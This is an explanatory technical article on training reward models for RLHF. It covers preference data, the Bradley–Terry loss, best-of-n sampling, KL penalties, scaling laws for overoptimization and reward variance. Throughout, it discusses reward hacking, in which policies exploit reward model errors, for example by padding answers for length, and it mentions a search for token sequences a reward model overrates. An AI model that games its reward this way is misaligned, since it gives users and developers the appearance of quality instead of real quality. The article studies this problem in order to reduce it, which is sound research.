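# Improving reward model training for language model alignment: ensembles, data quality and the choice of training signal

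## How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good people would judge the response to be. Improving a language model by trial and error requires far more judgments than people could supply, and nobody can write a formula for the quality of much of what users ask for, such as advice, summaries and conversation. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and use that model to score all other responses. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and the language model being trained the policy.

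RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied it to OpenAI's main language model at the time, GPT-3, on a broad range of everyday requests. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The paper's order of steps is still the standard outline for RLHF.

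### Demonstrations and preference pairs

Training starts with a pretrained model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in the work of Ouyang and colleagues) and the model learns to reproduce them. This gives a policy that follows instructions reasonably well, but the method soon reaches its limits because good demonstrations are expensive and qualities such as tone or tact have no single correct response that a labeler could write down. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

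The second step therefore collects preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. When a user asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was true as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The labeler chose the second answer. The dataset records this choice as a single bit, which could reflect a preference for the correct name, the caution or the greater length.

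Teams collect preference data in different ways. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. According to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, other teams ask labelers how strongly they prefer one response, sometimes on an eight-point scale, and then reduce the answer to "better" or "worse" before training. Lambert also stresses that the chosen response only has to be preferred to the alternative shown, so both may be wrong. Labelers don't always agree, and those who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

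### Fitting the reward model

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained or fine-tuned language model and replacing its last layer, which outputs next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number, the reward.

The labels are comparisons while the outputs are individual scores, so training needs an assumption that connects them. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, it sets

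P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A pulls ahead. Training then minimizes the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

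If the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.2, the difference is 1, the preference probability is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With the two scores swapped, the probability of the labeler's choice drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs the model ranks in the wrong order therefore have the largest effect. This corrects the model's mistakes, but it also means that a wrong label on an easy pair can do disproportionate damage.

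Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the choices of unfamiliar labelers by splitting their labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models predicted the unfamiliar labelers' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose judgments were in the training data. That is close to the rate at which the labelers agreed with each other.

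The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so it does not determine their absolute level. Adding 5 to both rewards in the example, making them 6.2 and 5.2, leaves the difference, the probability and the loss unchanged. The added amount can vary from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states more generally that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under the training objective described below. A reward of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and a response that scores 1.2 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 0.9 on another. Developers usually fix the constant by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their rewards so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. The constant does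 not affect how one reward model ranks responses to one prompt, but it complicates combining several reward models, each with its own offset.

### Choosing among responses and training the policy

A trained reward model can be used while training the language model or when the language model answers prompts. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also lists selecting examples for further fine-tuning as a use.

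The simplest method is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Nothing in the policy changes, but every answer costs n generations. The selection still produces a new distribution of outputs, and researchers measure how far it has moved from the original by the KL divergence: the average, over responses from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. For best-of-n the usual formula is

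KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling can be derived by ranking all possible responses by reward and giving each a position u between 0 and 1. A random response has a uniformly distributed position, while the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under the best-of-n density. The average of log u under that density is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.84 for n = 16 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000, so the divergence grows much more slowly than the number of responses sampled.

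Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the true KL divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, whereas the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when each response is very improbable and n is not too large, because the same response then hardly ever turns up twice. Long free-form answers tend to meet that condition, but one-word answers often don't.

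The alternative is to change the policy itself with reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names the common algorithms for this, which are called policy-gradient methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, limits how far one update can move the policy. It also trains a second network to predict the expected reward, so that a response is reinforced only if it scores above the prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs less computation because it replaces that prediction with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. If four responses score 1.2, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.1, the average is 0.5 and the differences from it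 are 0.7, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.6. The first two responses become more probable and the others less. Any constant that the reward model adds to every score for that prompt cancels out.

Left to itself, this process can go wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those it has learned from. Developers therefore usually subtract a KL penalty and maximize

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

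where the starting policy is normally the supervised fine-tuned model and β sets the price of moving away from it. The policy that maximizes this expression has a simple form: it multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 1, a lead of one point in reward makes a response 2.7 times as probable relative to its rival as before. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. Besides keeping the policy on familiar ground, the penalty stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

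How much protection the penalty gives is less clear. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied its strength and found that true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty worked much like stopping training early, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

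Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best policy so that the policy's own probabilities define an implicit reward, then trained the policy with the Bradley–Terry loss. Flaws in the preference pairs still affect the trained policy. Zhong and colleagues note that implicit rewards are generally worse at scoring responses than reward models trained for that purpose.

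### Proxy reward and gold reward

Training maximizes a score called the proxy reward. Researchers judge the result by the gold reward, a score they treat as the truth, which is ideally the considered judgment of people. Early in training the two usually rise together. Overoptimization occurs when further optimization still raises the proxy reward but the gold reward falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Many such declines come from reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task better. For instance, if labelers happened to favor long answers, the policy can raise its reward by padding its answers.

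To study this with people as the gold standard, researchers would need new human judgments at many points in many training runs. Gao and colleagues avoided that expense with a synthetic setup that later work has often borrowed. In place of people, they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues as the gold standard. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, and optimized policies against the proxies by best-of-n and by PPO. Because the gold model can easily score any response, they could plot both the proxy and gold rewards throughout optimization, and the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell.

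This setup is convenient but has two limitations. A gold model of this kind always labels consistently, whereas human labelers disagree on more than a quarter of pairs. The gold and proxy models also share the GPT-3 architecture, and the plots would not show an error common to both. The setup therefore provides good evidence about how a policy exploits the gap between two learned models, but weaker evidence about the gap between a learned model and people.

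Developers can address the problem in four ways. First, they can correct or filter the labels, or collect them more carefully. Second, they can change the training signal, using ratings, written assessments or grades against a list of criteria instead of a choice between two responses. Third, they can change the reward model itself by training it to ignore misleading cues such as length, combining several models into an ensemble, or estimating where its scores are unreliable. Fourth, they can retrain the reward model as the policy changes, because the policy's responses come to differ from those the reward model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the cycle of collecting comparisons, refitting the reward model and optimizing the policy can repeat indefinitely, although most of their own comparisons came from the supervised models.

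### Reward models in 2026

Developers can also train without a reward model when a program can check the answer, by running unit tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with a known result. The handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises making tasks checkable whenever possible, because a policy can exploit a learned approximation more easily than a programmatic check. Programs mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness, so developers still use reward models for it.

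Recent systems use both automatic checks and reward models. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a joint training stage that sends each response to either an automatic verifier or a reward model, depending on the task. NVIDIA then trained a specialist model for chat quality, mainly by RLHF with newly collected preference data. The report *GLM-5* (2026) describes a language model whose training combines rules, scalar reward models and generative reward models, which are language models that write an assessment before giving a score. According to the report, scalar models give steady scores and train efficiently, but they are easier to hack than generative models, which give noisier scores.

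Scalar reward models have become less dominant, though. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek no longer uses them for tasks that are hard to verify, and instead has the policy itself grade responses against written criteria. Some of the replacements still use much of the same mathematics. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another language model, describes a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference answer and was trained on preference pairs with much the same log loss as a scalar model.

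## How preference data and optimization limit the gain from RLHF

A reward model's errors do the most damage on the responses it scores highest, because optimization selects those. In an example of best-of-n sampling from Gao and colleagues, the prompt is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With ten samples, a proxy of 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", the correct answer, which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked a sentence about a tornado stirring up debris. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell to −0.34. A larger sample contains better responses, but also more that the proxy overrates.

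### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. For their main experiment Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters, trained each proxy on 90,000 comparisons, and tracked the gold reward as optimization went on. They plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the results:

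best-of-n: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)

A gain of 1 means one standard deviation of the gold reward. The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient in the training objective, which is also written β.

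The researchers found both formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fit the data. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and the gain there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and the gain there is βd. The table shows the results for round, illustrative values that don't come from the experiments. In the second row for each method, a better reward model has cut β by a fifth.

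| Method | α | β | d at the peak | KL divergence at the peak | Peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 (n ≈ 150) | 1.00 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.25 (n ≈ 1,400) | 1.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 0.10 | 7.4 | 55 | 0.74 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 0.08 | 15.6 | 245 | 1.25 |

In the first row, a straight line with slope α would give a gain of 2 at the peak, but the errors reduce it to 1. For best-of-n, the reduction at the peak is exactly half whatever the coefficients are. Increasing n to 60,000 lowers the gain to 0.66. The better reward model in the second row raises the attainable gain by a quarter, but reaching it takes more than nine times as many samples. For reinforcement learning, the location of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a small error in the fitted coefficients can move the predicted peak a long way.

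Larger reward models did better mainly because they had a smaller β, which made the gold reward decline more slowly. β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, so nearly all the benefit came from the smaller β.

More data also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data helped less than adding new data. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave a log loss of 0.684 on held-out pairs, compared with 0.655 for a single pass through 8,000 comparisons and 0.693 for guessing.

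Overoptimization was no worse with a larger policy. A policy of 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward and gained less than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty acted much like early stopping, but at a given divergence it also raised the proxy reward without raising the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. The researchers set the penalty to zero in all their other runs.

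Random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then selecting responses whose proxy reward is one point higher raises the expected gold reward by Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)), which is half a point if the variances are equal. The noise makes the expected gold reward rise more slowly, but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mostly to responses unlike those in the training data, where a cue such as length may no longer correlate with quality.

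### Why the gain follows the square root of the divergence

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a mathematical basis for the square root. If a reward's extreme values under the starting policy are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy at KL divergence K from the starting policy can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). This limit holds for every training algorithm.

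Mroueh also derived an upper bound on the gold reward when the policy optimizes a proxy. If the proxy's overestimate grows at least in proportion to a KL divergence, the bound becomes a square-root term minus a linear one, much like the fitted curve for best-of-n. This only partly explains the curve's shape, because Mroueh assumes the growing overestimate and does not explain why trained reward models overestimate in this way.

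The condition on extreme values also matters for the KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not exponentially rare. For example, a reward model might overrate a worthless response by 1,000 points, and the starting policy might produce that response once in a million times. A policy that produces it once in a hundred times gains 10 points of average reward, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is less than 0.1, so the penalty is small. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty lets true quality grow without limit.

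Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they examined. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score extremely high. The best sequence they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13, and it would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They warn that later reward models may differ, and that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

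Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, generalized the best-of-n ceiling. It grows as (log n)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for normal-like tails, giving the familiar square root, and smaller for heavier ones. They also trained policies with GRPO on a proxy whose scores they had stretched by raising them to powers between 6 and 10 while keeping their signs. This wouldn't change what best-of-n selects, because it preserves the order of the responses. But reinforcement learning also uses the size of the rewards, and under the usual KL penalty the gold reward stopped rising steadily with the proxy. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more severely, gave steadier results. Zhang and colleagues call the experiment a stress test, because common open reward models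 look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

### How much gain the comparisons can support

None of these ceilings contains the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply that part. They find that the attainable gold gain grows as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence the policy may reach.

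Their theory describes a simplified world. There is a large stock of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of them relevant. The starting policy chooses among the relevant responses without knowing anything about their rewards. The developer sees M comparisons and may then choose a new policy within the budget K. The average gain can't exceed

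σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The half of the bound that contains K is Mroueh's ceiling again. For any positive number t, a standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2. This limit is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Put another way, a budget of K allows about as much selection as choosing the best of e^K samples.

The half with M comes from counting responses, since M comparisons involve at most 2M different ones. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those yields only the average reward. Even a policy that knew the exact gold reward of every compared response, which is more than comparisons could reveal, could do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM that suit the prompt. The chance that a normal draw lies more than x above the mean falls off roughly as exp(−x²/(2σ²)), so the largest of N draws lies near the x at which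 N × exp(−x²/(2σ²)) equals 1. Solving for x gives σ√(2 log N), and the exact argument replaces N with 1 + 2pM.

Both limits apply at once, so the lower one sets the maximum gain. Neither depends on how the developer fits the reward model. In this simplified setting, an ensemble or a correction for label noise can bring a reward model closer to that limit but can't raise the limit.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to the upper bound. The developer takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which uses up the M comparisons and yields a complete ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt, as far as the budget allows. Its gain approaches σ√(2 × min(K, log(p√(2M)))) when both the budget and the data are large. Taking the square root of M halves its logarithm, so this gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound.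 If the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win makes the gain grow in the same way, because the mistakes average out as the comparisons accumulate.

The theory doesn't reproduce the fall in gold reward in Gao and colleagues' curves. The proof uses the expected gold reward given the data as its proxy. With this proxy, a larger budget K never reduces the gain, which levels off once K exceeds what the data can support. Trained reward models are overconfident about unfamiliar responses, and optimizing against them eventually lowers the gold reward.

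### The test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

To check the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues repeated the synthetic setup with newer and larger models. The gold standard was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public dataset of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and arranged these in 300 pairs. This gave up to 300,000 comparisons, and the smallest training set had 600.

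The first test of each proxy used 128 other prompts, with 8,192 responses to each, and measured the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. The second test reweighted the same responses with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, to imitate an ideal run of reinforcement learning.

For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with clean labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward across ten training-set sizes M. A curve proportional to √M explained 80.3%, and one proportional to M explained 57.1%. The researchers also tested noisy labels by drawing each label at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them. With these labels, the square-root-of-log curve still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, noise and method, it explained between 94.7%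 and 99.2%.

These fits rule out anything like proportional growth, but they are weak evidence for the square root. Log M explained 99.0% in the first case and did slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, though statistical tests favored the square root for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The two are hard to distinguish with ten points because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) plotted against log M departs from a straight line by only about 4% of its total rise.

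In this experiment, prompt variety and training length increased along with M. The researchers enlarged the training set by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, and updated the proxy once per 600 comparisons. The proxy with the least data was therefore trained on two prompts with a single update, and the one with the most data on 1,000 prompts with 500 updates. Part of the measured effect may come from prompt variety or longer training. Gao and colleagues' finding that repeated passes hardly help counts against training length as the main cause, at least for their models. Prompt variety is harder to rule out, because Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found that a reward model improved more from additional prompts than from additional responses to the same prompts.

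### What slow growth means for the budget

Squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million, doubles log M and so raises the leading term √(log M) by only 41%. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 raises it by 3%. The fitted curves also contain the constant a, so the percentage gain in a particular project can differ, but progress is still fast at first and then very slow. A team that already has hundreds of thousands of comparisons should expect little from doubling them with more of the same kind.

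Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the budget K grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. The upper bound justifies adding 2.3 to K for each tenfold increase in data, and the ranking method that provably works justifies adding half that. In best-of-n sampling, K is roughly log n − 1, so n should grow at a rate between √M and M.

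The rule determines how the budget should change but not where it should start. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, and Aouad and colleagues describe it as a stylized measure of how well preference data carries over from one prompt to another. A budget found for best-of-n also doesn't suit PPO, which uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. A developer would still have to locate the peak once, with fresh human judgments or a stronger reward model, and could then use the rule to adjust the budget as data accumulates.

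### How far the evidence reaches

The gold standard in both scaling studies is itself a reward model, and the riddle shows how such a standard can go wrong. With 30,000 samples, the proxy in Gao and colleagues' example selected an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than its score for the sponge answer. Aouad and colleagues leave testing with human preferences to future work.

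*WorldPM* (2025) trained reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs built from user votes on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Loss on held-out pairs fell as a power law where one answer was objectively better or where the test tried to trick the model, but showed no clear trend on subjective, open-ended comparisons. These results measure prediction loss rather than gains in a trained policy, so they don't test the square-root law directly. But they suggest that a single law for the effect of more comparisons may not cover both factual accuracy and taste.

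The assumption that rewards are normally distributed is also only approximate. Aouad and colleagues found that the gold rewards for all four test prompts they examined were skewed toward low scores. The curve still fit, which suggests that the exact shape of the distribution matters little. The assumption that rewards are independent seems to me a more serious inaccuracy, because generalizing from one response to similar ones is what makes a real reward model useful.

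In the theory, comparisons give no information about responses outside them, but every test response in the experiment was new. The whole gain therefore came from generalization, which the theory represents only through p. So the formula is a good summary of the measurements, but the proof explains them only by analogy.

Finally, best-of-n and reweighting don't train a policy, and training one yields a smaller gain from the same reward model. Hou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with PPO, mostly on mathematics, science and coding tasks with known answers, so their results on those tasks don't depend on a gold model. With a reward model of the same size and four responses per prompt, the average over five benchmarks rose from 50.7 to 52.3. Best-of-n with the same reward model improved much more. Sampling more responses per prompt during training helped up to about four responses,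 but more added little. Further training kept raising the proxy reward but improved benchmark scores only marginally. One possible reason is reward variance, which affects how quickly a policy learns but not which response best-of-n selects. The square-root law is therefore better read as a limit on the gain a reward model can support than as a forecast of the gain from training.

### The same curve without a reward model

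The quality of policies trained with DPO and similar methods also peaks and then falls. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They varied how far each policy could move from its starting point and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence from the starting point grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Loosely constrained policies often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

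Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The hump is therefore well supported, but which equation best describes it remains uncertain.

There is no separate reward model to exploit, so the decline must have another cause. Rafailov and colleagues point out that preference pairs constrain only the responses they contain. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and labelers compared the first two twice, with opposite results. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy treats those two alike. It is equally low whether the policy splits its probability evenly between them or puts almost all of it on the third response, which no labeler saw. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved probability onto sequences absent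 from the training data.

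## Why accuracy alone does not predict how useful a reward model is

Tracking the gold reward through a full optimization run takes a lot of resources, so developers usually choose a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model scores the better response higher. Random guessing gives 50%.

Accuracy depends only on which of two responses the reward model scores higher, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 10. Every misranked pair counts equally, even if the policy would almost never produce either response. Each test pair must have a preferred response, so accuracy does not measure how the model scores two equally good answers. The test pairs also usually come from language models other than the one the developer wants to train.

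### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Razin and colleagues examined the first of these omissions, the size of the gaps. For a given prompt and policy, they define reward variance as the average squared distance between a response's reward and the policy's mean reward. This equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses drawn independently from the policy. A reward model therefore has high variance if it gives widely different rewards to the responses this policy is likely to produce.

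The connection with learning is easiest to see in a policy that has one adjustable parameter for each possible response. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the parameter for response y is

probability of y × (reward of y − average reward)

Squaring these terms and adding them up gives at most the reward variance, because a squared probability is never larger than the probability itself. The norm of the gradient is therefore at most the standard deviation of the rewards. If the policy's likely responses all score about the same, the gradient is close to zero and provides little training signal.

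A small gradient could in principle grow quickly once training starts. Razin and colleagues proved that it doesn't, because the higher derivatives shrink along with it. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the average is over the training prompts and the variance is that of the starting policy. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as to the proxy. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long.

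Two reward models can rank responses identically and still differ greatly in this respect. Suppose a policy answers a prompt in one of four ways:

| Response | Probability | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct but muddled | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Gibberish | one in a million | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both models are perfectly accurate and use the full range from 0 to 1, and best-of-n sampling would select the same responses with either. But model 2 uses nearly all of its range to separate gibberish from everything else, and the policy hardly ever produces gibberish. The reward variance is 0.098 for model 1 and 0.00006 for model 2, a ratio of about 1,600. In the first training step, the gradient for the best response is 0.2 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.104 with model 1 and 0.2 × (1 − 0.987) = 0.0026 with model 2. Every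 reward gap among the three likely responses is 40 times smaller with model 2, so training takes 40 times as long. The theorem's lower bound on training time rises only about twelvefold, so the cube root can understate the delay.

Multiplying model 2's scores by 40 may not solve the problem. Razin and colleagues warn that developers estimate the gradient from a limited number of samples, so scaling up a weak signal also scales up the sampling noise. In their preliminary experiments, scaling up the rewards did not change the results. Common versions of GRPO divide by the spread of rewards within each group of responses, which would remove most of the difference between the two models in this example, but would also amplify small gaps whether they reflect quality or error.

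### A perfectly accurate model can be the slower one

Razin and colleagues also proved that, for any starting policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can make improvement arbitrarily slow, while an almost completely inaccurate one can make it much faster. The accurate model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to produce. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above all the others, which it may rank in reverse order. With N possible responses, it can rank as few as a fraction 2/N of pairs correctly, or 0.2% for N = 1,000. Training still moves the policy quickly toward the good response, in a time at most proportional to 1 divided by that response's starting probability.

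This does not make inaccuracy desirable. The theorem is about how long training takes to achieve a given improvement, which matters because developers often stop after a few passes through the prompts. With longer training, an inaccurate reward model is more likely to cause reward hacking. The general version of the theorem shows that, at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast improvement and others to slow improvement.

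Variance also depends on the policy. For example, two reward models might each give a high score to a different good response and the same low score to all others. A policy that never produces the response the first model scores highly gets a constant reward from that model, but may learn quickly from the second. Another policy may learn faster from the first model, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

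The proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. The bound on training time applies to ordinary language models, but the comparisons between reward models apply only to policies with a separate parameter for each response. Real training uses sampled gradients and shared parameters, so the comparisons needed an experimental test.

### When a proxy beat the true reward

For that test, Razin and colleagues used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. They relabeled a public preference dataset with it and trained five proxy reward models, replacing between 0% and 100% of the dataset's pairs with on-policy pairs. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking of responses but shrank the gaps between their rewards, which made it perfectly accurate with low variance. They put all the rewards on a common scale and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against each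 reward model. The table shows some of the reward models. Off-policy accuracy is measured on the dataset's original responses, which other language models wrote.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
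| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. This advantage was temporary, since the gold reward leveled off sooner with a proxy and sometimes fell. Training with accurate models also typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

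After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy (averaged over on-policy and off-policy pairs), and 0.94 with a simple average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including one that the researchers deliberately made accurate but with low reward variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy is partly a product of the design. The off-policy results are more worrying for anyone who relies on benchmarks, because the proxy with no on-policy pairs had the highest off-policy accuracy of the five, yet models of this kind raised the gold reward poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

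A second experiment combined four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters with several policies of up to 3 billion. The reward model that produced the highest gold reward differed from policy to policy. One of the four had the highest variance for every policy, and high variance speeds up training toward whatever outputs the reward model scores highly. Training with this model raised its score the most, but the model was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise to match.

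### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Accuracy also counts all ranking errors equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed the effects of individual errors with the same kind of gradient. An error on a response that the policy almost never produces has little influence, because the error's effect is multiplied by the response's probability. Errors on responses that score below the policy's average are usually harmless too, since training makes those responses less likely anyway.

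Some reward model errors can help training. Suppose the average reward is 0.3, a mediocre response has reward 0.6 and probability 0.3, and the best response has reward 1 and probability 0.01. The gradient is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 for the best one. Training therefore favors the mediocre response at first, and Shang and colleagues proved that it can stay near such a response for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score avoids this delay. Shang and colleagues used this theory to weight ranking errors by the harm they do. Across three families of language models, the resulting measures usually predicted the outcome of RLHF better than accuracy did, but the correlation was weak in some cases.

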